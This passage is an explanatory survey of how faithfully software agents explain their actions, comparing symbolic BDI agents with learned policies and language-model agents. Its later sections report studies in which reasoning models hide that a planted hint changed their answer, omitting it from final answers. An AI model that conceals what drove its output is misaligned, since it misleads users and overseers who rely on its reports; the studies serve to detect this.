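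*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the human and the robot should correct each other, because neither is likely to start with a complete model of the task. The human can interrupt the robot to start a conversation, and the robot can start one when the human does something it didn't expect. A language model processes what they say, and the human's and the robot's models of the task can both change. The framework is theoretical, so there is no evidence yet that such conversations find the right difference. But it covers a case that the minimal explanation handles badly. If the colleague has just walked through the courtyard gate, the agent's explanation that the gate was locked is faithful to its model, but that model needs correcting.

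## What a symbolic explanation leaves out

According to Sado and colleagues, generating explanations for a BDI agent is "straightforward" because its reasoning is symbolic and its log typically keeps all its earlier mental states and actions. A stronger claim is that such explanations are faithful by construction, meaning the system's design rules out unfaithful ones.

*Moxia* (2026) describes a system for answering mathematical questions that takes this approach. One component solves the problem and records each step, and a second component turns those steps into text. The second component has no access to the problem, so it can't add a step that the solver didn't take. The system answered 4,780 test questions correctly and gave a derivation for 4,770 of them. For seven of the other ten, it reported that no explanation was available instead of making one up.

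A mathematical derivation contains the steps that lead to its answer, but an agent's action also depends on its sensors, its other plans in progress and decisions that its programmer made. To claim that explanations of actions are faithful by construction, and that people can rely on them, one has to assume four things:

1. The agent reports only items that the program used to make the decision.
2. The record contains everything that affected the decision.
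3. Picking a few items from the record doesn't give a misleading picture.
4. The symbols mean what the recipient takes them to mean.

### A tie-break reported as a preference

The coffee agent that takes the first applicable plan in its file can report a preference it doesn't have. De Silva and colleagues found that many BDI languages choose between applicable plans arbitrarily or by their order in the program, and that changing this means rewriting part of the interpreter. Gwendolen, the language that Koeman and colleagues used for their "why did you do that?" button, also takes the first applicable plan by default.

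Koeman and colleagues published a trace from a small robot with two plans. One stops the robot when somebody presses a switch on its side. The other has no condition and prints a reading from the obstacle sensor. In the trace, somebody has pressed the switch, so both plans are applicable, and the robot selects the stopping plan. The trace gives no reason for this choice. If a goal-plan tree represented the choice as a "one" node, Winikoff's formula would produce the explanation that the robot preferred stopping to printing the reading.

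That sounds sensible, probably because any programmer would want a stop switch to take priority. But if the robot takes the first applicable plan and a later programmer swaps the two plans, the robot would print readings forever and ignore the switch. Under the formula, it would then count as preferring printing to stopping.

### Two intentions that spend the same money

Suppose Jo also asks the coffee agent to order lunch, and Jo's account holds enough for lunch or for coffee from the shop, but not both. The agent checks that it has money and sets off for the shop. Because it alternates between its two intentions, it pays for lunch on the way. Its payment at the shop then fails, so it goes to the kitchen instead.

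If someone asks the agent why it went to the kitchen, it can answer that a staff card was available, Ann was out and it had no money. All of this is true, but the answer leaves out that the agent had enough money when it set off and then spent it on lunch.

Winikoff's debugger avoids such cases by assuming that an agent finishes one plan before doing anything else. Koeman and colleagues dropped this assumption, and their explainer uses the intention's number to trace an action back to the event that triggered it. This excludes unrelated events from the answer, but it also excludes the lunch order, which belongs to a different intention.

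The recipient could then ask why the agent believed that the account was empty. If the lunch plan updated that belief, the explainer would find the lunch order. But if the agent learned it by checking the balance, the explanation would end at "percept", Koeman and colleagues' term for information from the environment. The trace would contain both the payment and the new balance, but no record that the payment caused the change.

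Plans that run at the same time on different processors could make this harder, because a log that lists their steps in sequence may show an order that had no effect on what happened. *On the external concurrency of current BDI frameworks for MAS* (2024) observes that discussions of concurrency in BDI systems rarely cover parallel execution.

### Reasons that stayed with the programmer

When a new belief triggers a plan, the program may not contain a goal for that plan, so the agent can explain what caused its action but not what the action was for. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, using the example of an agent with a plan to make tea when it is thirsty. The agent can report that thirst triggered the plan, but its program doesn't include the goal of having tea. Similarly, a robot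 may go to its charger because its battery is low without having a goal of keeping the battery charged.

Bordini and colleagues address this by attaching every plan to a goal and putting the agent's reactions inside the plan they serve. They tested this on an agent that announces a task, collects bids from eleven other agents and awards a contract. In the ordinary Jason version, the plans for responding to bids are separate from the plan that announces the task. In the new version, they are part of the plan for collecting bids, so the agent can identify which goal each response serves. The new version also ran faster, though Bordini and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their example.

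The explanation still leaves out some of the programmer's reasons. The agent stops waiting for bids after four seconds. It could report that the deadline had passed, but it couldn't explain why the deadline was four seconds rather than ten, which matters to a bidder that needs six seconds to bid.

### A true answer that misleads

An agent can record everything relevant and still give a misleading answer. Koeman and colleagues tried their method on a program for a drone that inspects oil rigs. The drone chooses a route between the rig's legs based on wind speed, wind direction and how much risk seems acceptable. If it cited only the wind to explain its route, it would be truthfully naming a factor the program used. But the operator might conclude that the weather had left no alternative, when accepting a different level of risk would have produced another route.

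Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) note in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* that any comprehensible explanation leaves something out. Someone therefore has to decide which omissions are acceptable.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this decision is part of defining faithfulness. Its main example is the notice an American lender sends to explain why it refused someone credit. Which reasons belong in the notice depends on what it is meant to explain, the disclosure rules and the purpose of those rules. Likewise, an operator who can change the drone's acceptable level of risk needs to know about it, but an engineer testing the wind sensor may not.

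### "There was a person ahead"

A delivery robot might stop in a corridor and say, "I stopped because there was a person ahead," when there was only a coat stand. Its classifier, a learned program that labels camera images, had mislabeled the coat stand as a person. The explanation is faithful because the belief "person ahead" did make the robot stop. But the listener takes it as a statement about the corridor, when the robot has recorded only the classifier's label.

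Agiollo and Omicini (2025) point out in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that an agent's beliefs are its own view of the environment, which may be partial or inaccurate. If the robot used Koeman and colleagues' method, asking why it believed there was a person wouldn't help much, because the answer would again be "percept".

The belief may also leave out the classifier's uncertainty. One system in de Silva and colleagues' survey estimates the probability of different percepts but adds only the most probable one to the agent's beliefs. If the delivery robot did this, it would say "there was a person ahead" whether the probability was 55% or 99%.

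*Moxia* has a similar weakness. A language model extracts values such as n = 7 and k = 3 from the question and passes them to the solver. If the language model misreads the question, the answer will be wrong even if every step of the derivation is correct.

The choice of words can cause misunderstandings too. Koeman and colleagues translate symbols into English with a dictionary written for each application. The drone's dictionary turns `enactRoute(route2, t2)` into "enact route2 with target t2". The drone's developers helped write this dictionary and later confirmed that the explanations would be useful to operators, but the operators might read the words differently.

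### What a better log can fix

Better logging would solve some of these problems completely and others only in part.

| Missing from the answer | What a better log could add | What it could not add |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent took one applicable plan and not another | The rule it used, such as "first in the file" | Why the programmer chose that order |
| The effect of another intention | Every step, with the number of its intention | The causal link, unless the program specifies the effects of actions |
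| A relevant factor that the agent recorded but didn't mention | Nothing | A way to decide what this recipient needs |
| The fact that a belief was false | The camera image and the classifier's score | Why the classifier made the mistake |
| The purpose of a plan | Nothing, if the programmer never wrote it down | The purpose |

Changing the program can close some of the remaining gaps. In JACK, another BDI language, the programmer can write plans for choosing between other plans. Such a plan might pick whichever applicable plan has succeeded most often. The agent could then truthfully give the success rate as its reason.

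Research on scheduling intentions could help an explainer with the lunch problem. De Silva and colleagues describe schedulers that use the preconditions and effects of actions to predict when one intention will interfere with another. An explainer could use the same information to connect the payment for lunch to the empty account.

False beliefs are harder to deal with. Sado and colleagues describe an agent, ARTUE, that compares its observations with what its plan led it to expect. When they differ, it looks for a hidden fact that would explain the difference. A delivery robot that did this might hypothesize that a "person" who hadn't moved for an hour was not a person. But that hypothesis would be about the corridor, and the robot would still have stopped because of its original belief.

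### Writing and maintaining the symbols

Besides the plan library, programmers have to supply the names, annotations and dictionary that explanations depend on. Sado and colleagues classify explainable BDI agents as domain-specific, which means much of this work can't be reused for a different agent in a different environment.

Someone also has to update all of this when the environment changes. If the university replaces the kitchen machine with one that makes good coffee and nobody changes the annotation, the coffee agent will keep avoiding the kitchen and explaining that the coffee there is bad. That explanation is faithful, because the annotation did determine the choice, but it is wrong about the coffee.

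Interactions between plans add to the developer's work. AgentSpeak(XL), an extended version of AgentSpeak, relies on the developer to specify whether one plan helps or hinders another. A library of 50 plans has 1,225 pairs to consider. De Silva and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate all the interactions between goals in an agent that runs for a long time. There seem to be few published figures on how much time developers spend on such work.

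An agent also can't explain its failure to do something that nobody wrote a plan for. Suppose there is a free coffee machine on the next floor but the agent has no plan for using it. On a day with no staff card, no money and no Ann, the agent would report that none of its plans applied, and the recipient might conclude that there was no way to get coffee. De Silva and colleagues mention a measure called coverage, which estimates how completely an agent's plans deal with the situations it might face. Schedulers use it to decide which intention to work on first, but an agent could also use it to warn that its list of options may be incomplete.

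Some agents create some of their own plans. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) describes an agent with a library of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Experts write some of the policies, and the agent calculates others while running and stores them for reuse. The agent can still identify which goal a stored policy serves. But to explain why the policy selects a particular action, it would need the costs and probabilities from the original calculation, which may be out of date by then.

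Other researchers have had agents learn context conditions from experience. If the coffee agent learned to try Ann's office only before ten o'clock, it could report that condition, but the reason for it would be in a record of past trips. Agiollo and Omicini find machine learning used in every part of the BDI model, from forming beliefs to carrying out actions, and count dozens of new frameworks each year. As these methods spread, a larger share of an agent's readable statements will come from sources it can't explain by quoting another statement.

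Working explanation systems are still rare. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves, including many that aren't symbolic agents. Most of the approaches were only conceptual, and the field had no standard way to evaluate them. Koeman and colleagues built a prototype, but it answers only "why?" questions, and they left "why not?" questions for future work.

### Checking a partial account

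An incomplete explanation can still be valuable if people can test its claims. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls an explanation tool inherently faithful if people can check the explanation's central claim by running the decision-making model itself. Methods that rely on an approximation of the model don't qualify. A symbolic agent can meet this standard if someone has stored its program and the beliefs it held when it made the decision.

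Suppose the coffee agent's file lists the shop first, then the office, then the kitchen. It says that it went to the shop because it had money, Ann was out and it preferred the shop to the kitchen. An engineer can test the first two reasons much as Debrief would, by changing a belief and repeating the decision, and the third by reordering the file:

- **It had money.** Without this belief, the agent goes to the kitchen, so money was a real reason.
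- **Ann was out.** If the engineer adds the belief that Ann is in, the agent still goes to the shop. Her absence made no difference.
- **It preferred the shop.** If the engineer moves the kitchen to the top of the file, the agent goes to the kitchen. The order of the plans decided the matter, and the agent had no such preference.

Two of the three reasons fail the test, but the engineer can find this out in a few minutes and knows what to correct. The same approach works for the delivery robot. Running its program again can show that the robot would have kept going if it hadn't believed there was a person in the corridor. The engineer then knows to look at the camera image, because the rerun can't show whether the person was there.

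## Compared with agents that learn

Unlike the coffee agent, a learned agent has no beliefs or plans that an engineer can edit to test its reasons. Explanations of its actions have to come from studying its behaviour or from text it generates about itself, and either kind of explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. People use learned agents anyway because these agents can do work that nobody knows how to write a plan library for.

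### Tasks nobody wrote a plan for

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on large language models on two sets of tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, a customer service simulation, the agent has to search for, rebook and cancel flights through the airline's software. An agent using o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, completed 28 of the 50 tasks. AssistantBench consists of requests for information that takes several steps to find on the web. An agent using GPT-4.1, from the same month, completed two of 33. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores probably understate what such agents can do now.

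A BDI agent would probably make fewer mistakes than a learning agent on requests that its programmer had foreseen. Cancelling a flight is a fixed procedure, and an interpreter doesn't skip steps. But customers combine requests, change their minds and leave out details. When its plans don't cover a request, the agent can only report that no plan applied. The web is harder still, because different sites need different plans and keep changing.

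No published test seems to give both kinds of agent the same open-ended tasks, so the case for learned agents rests largely on what people use them for. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) mentions software engineering and scientific discovery, and it is hard to imagine a plan library that would cover either.

Most of the work of explaining a BDI agent's actions comes at the start, when people write the plans, names and annotations. After that, each answer takes little effort. With a learned agent, nobody has to write plans, but each explanation needs further computation, often by another model, and someone then has to check whether the explanation is true.

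### Whether readable policies perform worse

If a readable program could do a learned agent's job equally well, nobody would need to explain the unreadable one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that this is often possible. She thinks readable models often lose no significant accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, though many people assume they must. One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. She also points out that no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful, because an explanation that was could replace the model.

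Rudin's example makes a single prediction from a few named facts. An agent makes many choices in a row, often from images or text, and the evidence for agents is less clear. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained small programs to imitate expert neural networks. They found that no single type of program gave the best balance of readability and performance across tasks, so a developer can't assume that decision trees, for example, will always be the right choice.

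In at least one system, readability does limit performance. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes scheduling policies written as programs, which make nested decisions up to a chosen depth. The paper proves that deeper programs give stronger policies, but it acknowledges that people find large programs hard to understand, and it limits the depth to four.

Both sides of the dispute can be right about different tasks. Rudin's argument is a good reason to try a readable policy first when the inputs already have names and a few of them are enough to choose the action. It helps less with an airline customer's rambling message, for which nobody has a short list of relevant facts.

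### Fitting rules to a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its parameters to earn more. The result is a policy that takes the current state and returns an action. If the policy is a neural network, a developer can still look for readable rules that would have made the same choices, which is called rule extraction. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, do it in four steps:

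1. They choose a vocabulary. For a car at a junction, it includes statements such as "this vehicle is closer than that distance" and "this vehicle is crossing". The possible actions are slowing down, keeping the same speed and speeding up.
2. They run the policy and record each state together with the action it chose.
3. They translate these pairs into the vocabulary. The state becomes a list of facts. The rules must derive the chosen action from those facts, and must not derive the others.
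4. A program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. Inductive logic programming is the general name for finding logical rules in this way.

They also used two settings with several agents. In RWARE, two robots move shelves around a simulated warehouse. Each robot sees only three cells in every direction, and the robots earn a reward only when a requested shelf reaches its destination. In Simple Adversary, two agents guard a landmark against a third agent, which doesn't know which of two landmarks is the real target. ILASP produced ten rules for one of the warehouse robots, including these three, here in simplified notation:

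```
forward  if  carrying nothing; requested shelf north, distance 0 or 1
right    if  carrying a requested shelf; destination east, distance 1 or more
load     if  carrying nothing; requested shelf east, distance 0;
             requested shelf south, distance 0
```

The rules are much easier to read than a network's parameters, but people can still misread them. Veronese and colleagues interpret the loading rule to mean that the robot is one cell below a requested shelf, but the printed rule puts the shelf at distance 0 in both directions, which presumably means that the robot is already in the shelf's cell. The vocabulary also can't express which way the robot is facing. Unless "north" means "straight ahead", the rules lack information that every turn depends on, and ILASP could not add it.

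Extracted rules also contain conditions but no goals. In Simple Adversary, one rule makes a guard move down when the adversary is nearby in that direction. Veronese and colleagues explain that the guard does this to direct the adversary away. They may be right, but that purpose is their interpretation, whereas a BDI agent could report the goal its action serves.

### What 95% fidelity can hide

The fidelity of extracted rules is the share of states in which the rules and the policy choose the same action. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, treat fidelity as another name for faithfulness, which they define as how similar the explanation's logic is to the algorithm's. Counting matching actions doesn't measure that similarity. For example, the made-up rule about the best coffee matched the coffee agent's choices perfectly, but the agent was following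 the order of its file.

Fidelity can be misleading even about behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot's learned policy keeps going when the corridor is clear and stops when there is a person ahead. A developer records 10,000 states, 100 of them with a person ahead, and compares three sets of rules with the policy:

| Rules | Matches in 9,900 clear states | Matches in 100 states with a person | Fidelity |
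|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 9,500 | 0 | 95% |
| Set B | 9,400 | 100 | 95% |
| "Always keep going" | 9,900 | 0 | 99% |

Sets A and B have the same fidelity, but anyone who relied on set A would conclude that the robot never stops for people, while set B only makes the robot look too cautious. The rule "always keep going" scores highest but is useless for judging whether the robot is safe.

Reporting fidelity separately for each action would expose the problem, as long as the record includes the rare states. If a situation comes up on average once in 10,000 states, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Small error rates also add up over a run. If the mismatches are independent, rules with 95% fidelity will match every step of a 20-step run only 36% of the time.

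Veronese and colleagues report a different score, the activation rate. It measures how often, when the agent took a given action, the rules also derived that action. In the warehouse, the score for the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The score is more lenient than fidelity because it ignores any other actions the rules derive at the same time. Rules that always derived every action would get 100% for each one. Veronese and colleagues also define the score for a full set as the sum of the scores for separate actions, so with four actions, 30% may mean an even weaker match than it seems to.

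The rules captured loading better than movement, because loading a shelf has one purpose, whereas a robot can turn right by turning left three times. When Veronese and colleagues tested the same rules in larger warehouses, the scores fell, though loading stayed fairly high. In the landmark game, the adversary eventually almost stopped moving up and down, and the scores for those two rare actions dropped to zero.

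Developers can still learn from such rules. The warehouse robots' rules kept changing after the robots' rewards had levelled off, so the policies were probably still changing too. But a robot that used these rules to answer "why did you do that?" would often have no rule that even predicted its action.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can answer the same question in fluent English without any rule extraction. It generates an explanation as it generates any other text, one piece at a time, calculating each piece from its parameters and the text so far. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model has no access to the internal process behind its earlier output when it explains that output. The coffee agent's program can look up the belief that it had money, but a language model has no such entry to retrieve, so "I had money" may be no more than a likely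 continuation of the conversation.

Reasons that the model writes before it acts are more promising. Many models produce a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer and can influence it. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the prompt can also affect the answer directly. If that direct influence decides the answer, the reasoning may look sensible and even agree with the answer without having produced it.

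Researchers look for such cases by planting hints. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions in a two-step test:

1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion that the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
2. They had another model judge whether the chain of thought admitted that the hint had changed the answer. Merely repeating the hint didn't count.

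DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to solve problems through long chains of thought. It acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. The rates for two other reasoning models, from the Qwen and Gemini families, were 47% and 68%, and no non-reasoning model exceeded 13%.

How often models reported using a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, the reasoning models reported using it only 17–35% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model reported that this was why it had changed its answer. In some of these cases the hint may not have caused the change, because models also switched answers 1–5% of the time without a hint, compared with usually 10–30% with one.

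Chua and Evans suspect that training partly explains the difference between the two kinds of model. Developers often train non-reasoning models with a second model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of the scoring model, it preferred responses that didn't mention the hint's influence. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the scoring models that developers use.

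Young (2026) ran a larger test in *Lie to Me*, giving 12 reasoning models 498 questions each, with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the answer in the hint. The rate of disclosing the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably better at disclosing it.

Young measured disclosure in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and three models judged the cases it couldn't settle. The two methods gave quite different results for the same text:

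| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably so large because a chain of thought can mention an opinion without indicating that it determined the answer. Deciding what counts as disclosure is a bigger obstacle to checking a model's reasons than money, since the first method cost Young only $48.99, about half a cent per case.

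The final answer that the user sees may be less informative than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though final answers may also omit it because they are short.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it leaves out a hint. They took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the chain of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

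Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. With one small model and the professor hint, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint. But a user normally gets one explanation, and if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still include a mention 89% of the time. For black squares and metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

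The coffee agent that leaves out the order of its plans also gives an incomplete answer, but a programmer can look up the agent's selection rule and add it to future answers. Nobody can do the same for a language model's deference to professors, because no line of its program specifies that behavior.

Even so, a model's explanations can contain information about its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation of one decision helps an observer predict the same model's decisions in related cases. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered cases, explanations improved predictions by 11–37% on a normalized scale. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to information about themselves. However, 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, and someone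 given only one explanation can't easily tell whether to trust it.

A tool's description can also distort what an agent reports about itself. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents reported on their own state each time they called a tool. When a tool's description suggested that using it would bring relief, the reports shifted towards relief, mainly because of the description, even though the agent's situation stayed the same.

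According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of how faithful its models are. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they use different methods, so the results are hard to compare.

### Explaining a whole run

A language-model agent's log can include every message, tool call and tool result. It resembles a BDI trace but doesn't record which earlier entries led to a given action. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent misreads a value, a second agent uses it in a calculation, and the mistake becomes visible in the final answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that these agents can also fail silently where an ordinary program would report an error.

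Researchers have therefore built methods that reconstruct the missing links. To separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on, *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and Ahasanuzzaman, 2026) traces how decisions, tool results and messages depend on one another. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents, the method beat the alternatives tested but found the decisive step in less than half of the runs: 46.0% of those generated by an algorithm and 29.1% of those put together by hand.

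*DeFA* also builds a dependency graph and reports better accuracy than competing methods on another 300 runs. A BDI interpreter can record many such dependencies as it runs, but it can miss one between two intentions, as it did when the coffee agent spent its money on lunch.

Chaduvula and colleagues look for the kind of mistake an agent made rather than the exact step where it went wrong. They used GPT-5 to check each run against six requirements, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping track of the current situation. GPT-5 was not given the run's outcome. In the airline tasks, losing track of the situation was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this mistake succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. This is a drop of 36 percentage points, which Chaduvula and colleagues report in relative terms as a 49% reduction.

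These figures come from a small sample. The percentages fit 16 runs with the mistake, of which six succeeded, and 34 without it, of which 25 succeeded. That makes 31 successes, but the overall results list only 28. In the web tasks, wrong tool choices occurred only in failed runs, but this is very weak evidence because only two runs succeeded.

Knowing that a kind of mistake often accompanies failure doesn't explain why a particular run failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method that tests causes directly and also works when nothing went wrong. It finds the parts of the log that most influenced an action, then removes individual sentences from those parts and measures how much the action's probability changes.

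This method is close to what Debrief did with a simulated pilot's attributes. Like Debrief, it presumably misses causes when either of two sentences would have been enough to produce the action. It can show that a customer's message led the agent to cancel a flight, but not how the model interpreted the message.

### Putting a BDI agent in charge of learned parts

Some designs make decisions symbolically and use learning for other tasks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the high-level decisions to a BDI agent and uses learned components only for narrower jobs, such as classifying images. All the information that the components exchange also goes to the BDI agent and an attached explainer, so that everything relevant to a decision is available when someone asks about it. The designers had not yet implemented the architecture when they wrote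 the paper in 2022.

Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. If the rover abandons waypoint B and heads for C, it can explain that its sensors showed an obstacle on the way to B and that it isn't supposed to hit obstacles. It can also show the operator the image. Seeing such an image would have immediately exposed the delivery robot's mistake about the coat stand. The rover's answer faithfully explains how its belief about the obstacle led it to change its plan, but not why the classifier detected an obstacle.

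The rover can also answer questions about actions it has never tried. An inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The trace contains no attempt to go there, so the explainer gives the agent the instruction as a dry run. The agent reasons about it in the usual way and reports what prevents it from carrying out the plan. The rover then replies that, according to its map, X is closer to a drum of waste than it is allowed to go.

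The dry run uses the same program and beliefs as a real decision, so the answer matches what the rover would do at that moment. The designers expect that existing agents would need changes to support dry runs. One necessary change is to keep the rover from driving off if the instruction turns out to be allowed.

A dry run tests one instruction with one set of beliefs, so an inspector who wants to know that the rover will never choose to approach a drum needs a proof. For programs written in Gwendolen, a tool called AJPF can provide one by checking all the agent's possible decisions. But the proof covers only what the agent decides given its beliefs. If a learned component puts a drum in the wrong place on the map, the rover can drive up to it even though its decisions follow the rule.

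### Language models as writers

Language models can also help word a symbolic agent's explanations. *Scheduling That Speaks* used ChatGPT to interpret one of its readable policies. The policy remains a faithful account of the agent's decisions because it is the program that makes them, and anyone can check the interpretation against it.

For the coffee agent, a language model could turn the six factors behind fetching a card into smoother English than a fixed template would produce. The factors would be as faithful as before, but the model might add a claim they don't support. From "Ann was not in her office" and "a staff card was available", it might write, "Ann was out, so I had to use the kitchen machine." The agent didn't have to, because it had money for the shop. Showing the factors next to the sentence would let the recipient notice the addition.

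More ambitiously, a language model could write the plans, which could help with situations that no programmer foresaw. Young describes a related system, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program and the system then runs the program to solve it. As with the system in *Moxia*, the steps are faithful but the translation may be wrong. Young adds that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols.

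Suppose a language model writes the coffee agent a plan for using the free machine on the next floor that applies only before five o'clock. The interpreter treats this like any other plan, so the agent can faithfully report that it went upstairs because it was before five, but it can't explain why five o'clock matters. The language model will supply a reason, but that reason is generated text, with the problems described above. People can at least read the plan and question the condition before the agent uses it, which they can't do when a language model chooses an action while the agent is running.

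The interpreter also carries out the plan as written, whereas a language-model agent may not. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of 10,000 runs that identified departures from the plan as a separate kind of failure. The study also found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. A BDI agent with a bad plan would do damage too, but its trace would show which plan it followed.

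## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful and easy to check without helping the person who receives it, so researchers have to test whether it helps by trying it on people. Most have asked participants which explanations they like or how much they trust the agent, but these answers don't show whether participants can tell when the agent is wrong.

### Appropriate trust

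Winikoff and colleagues want explanations to give people an appropriate level of trust in a system. Trust is appropriate when people rely on the system where it is right and not where it is wrong. A higher trust score doesn't show that trust is appropriate, because people may be trusting the system more whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a search-and-rescue drone proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and an operator approves or rejects each one. These invented figures compare two kinds of explanation:

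| | Right actions approved (of 80) | Wrong actions approved (of 20) | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation A | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Explanation B | 64 | 4 | 68 |

A questionnaire would probably record the most trust with explanation A, since the operator approves more actions, both right and wrong. With A, the operator approves four more mistakes than with no explanation, whereas explanation B helps the operator catch most of the agent's mistakes. An experiment that included only the 80 right actions would show no difference between A and B.

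*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers from the previous decade, of which 59% included a user study, 9% used only a computed measure, and 32% had no evaluation. The user studies mostly involved fairly simple scenarios. Twenty-two of the papers gave trust as a reason for building agents that explain themselves. Only nine papers used BDI agents, so the experiments on BDI explanations are a small part of this research.

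### What people like to hear

*Do You Get It?* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) tested a pancake-making BDI agent's explanations of its actions. A program took the explanations directly from the agent's goals and beliefs. In their slides on the work, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, the researchers note that this approach needs only the agent's own model but may produce poor explanations. They therefore had people rate how natural each type of explanation sounded and how useful it would be for learning to make pancakes. The ratings depended partly on which action the agent was explaining. Winikoff lists this as one of four earlier studies whose results varied with the scenario.

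It makes sense to judge a training program's explanations by how well they help people learn, but this doesn't measure appropriate trust, because a trainee can learn a recipe from an explanation that misreports why the cook acted.

Winikoff and Sidorenko compared different combinations of factors. They recruited people through undergraduate lectures, emails to students and social media, and analysed trust using 74 responses. Participants read about SAM, an imaginary phone assistant whose owner usually walks or cycles home. SAM buys a bus ticket without asking, and the surprised owner presses a "please explain" button. Participants rated five possible explanations for how believable, acceptable and comprehensible they were, then ranked them.

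| Contents of the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and a valuing | First |
| Beliefs, a valuing, a goal and a link | Joint second |
| A valuing | Joint second |
| Beliefs | Joint fourth |
| Beliefs and a goal | Joint fourth |

The beliefs were that no bicycle was available and that there was money for a ticket. The valuing was that the bus was quicker than walking and that SAM believed speed mattered most to its owner. The link was that SAM had to buy a ticket so that its owner could take the bus.

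Including a valuing in an explanation made the odds that participants would prefer it about 11 times as high, compared with 2.3 times for beliefs and 1.7 times for a goal. Including a link reduced the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation had one, so its length may have caused the reduction.

Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single factor are too short, since participants preferred an explanation with beliefs and a valuing to one with only a valuing. But participants also preferred the valuing alone to the longer explanation with beliefs and a goal, so content seems to have mattered more than length. The evidence against Harbers and colleagues' fixed patterns is indirect, because those patterns produce explanations with one belief or one goal, and none of the five explanations tested took either form.

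The scenario may account for much of the result. SAM's owner had no bicycle but could still have walked home. The missing bicycle explains why SAM didn't suggest cycling, but only the valuing explains why it chose the bus over walking. If walking had been impossible, beliefs alone might have been enough to explain the choice.

Participants also could not tell whether speed had decided SAM's choice. Winikoff's formula can produce a valuing even when the agent has no preferences, so an agent can easily give a false reason of the kind people liked most.

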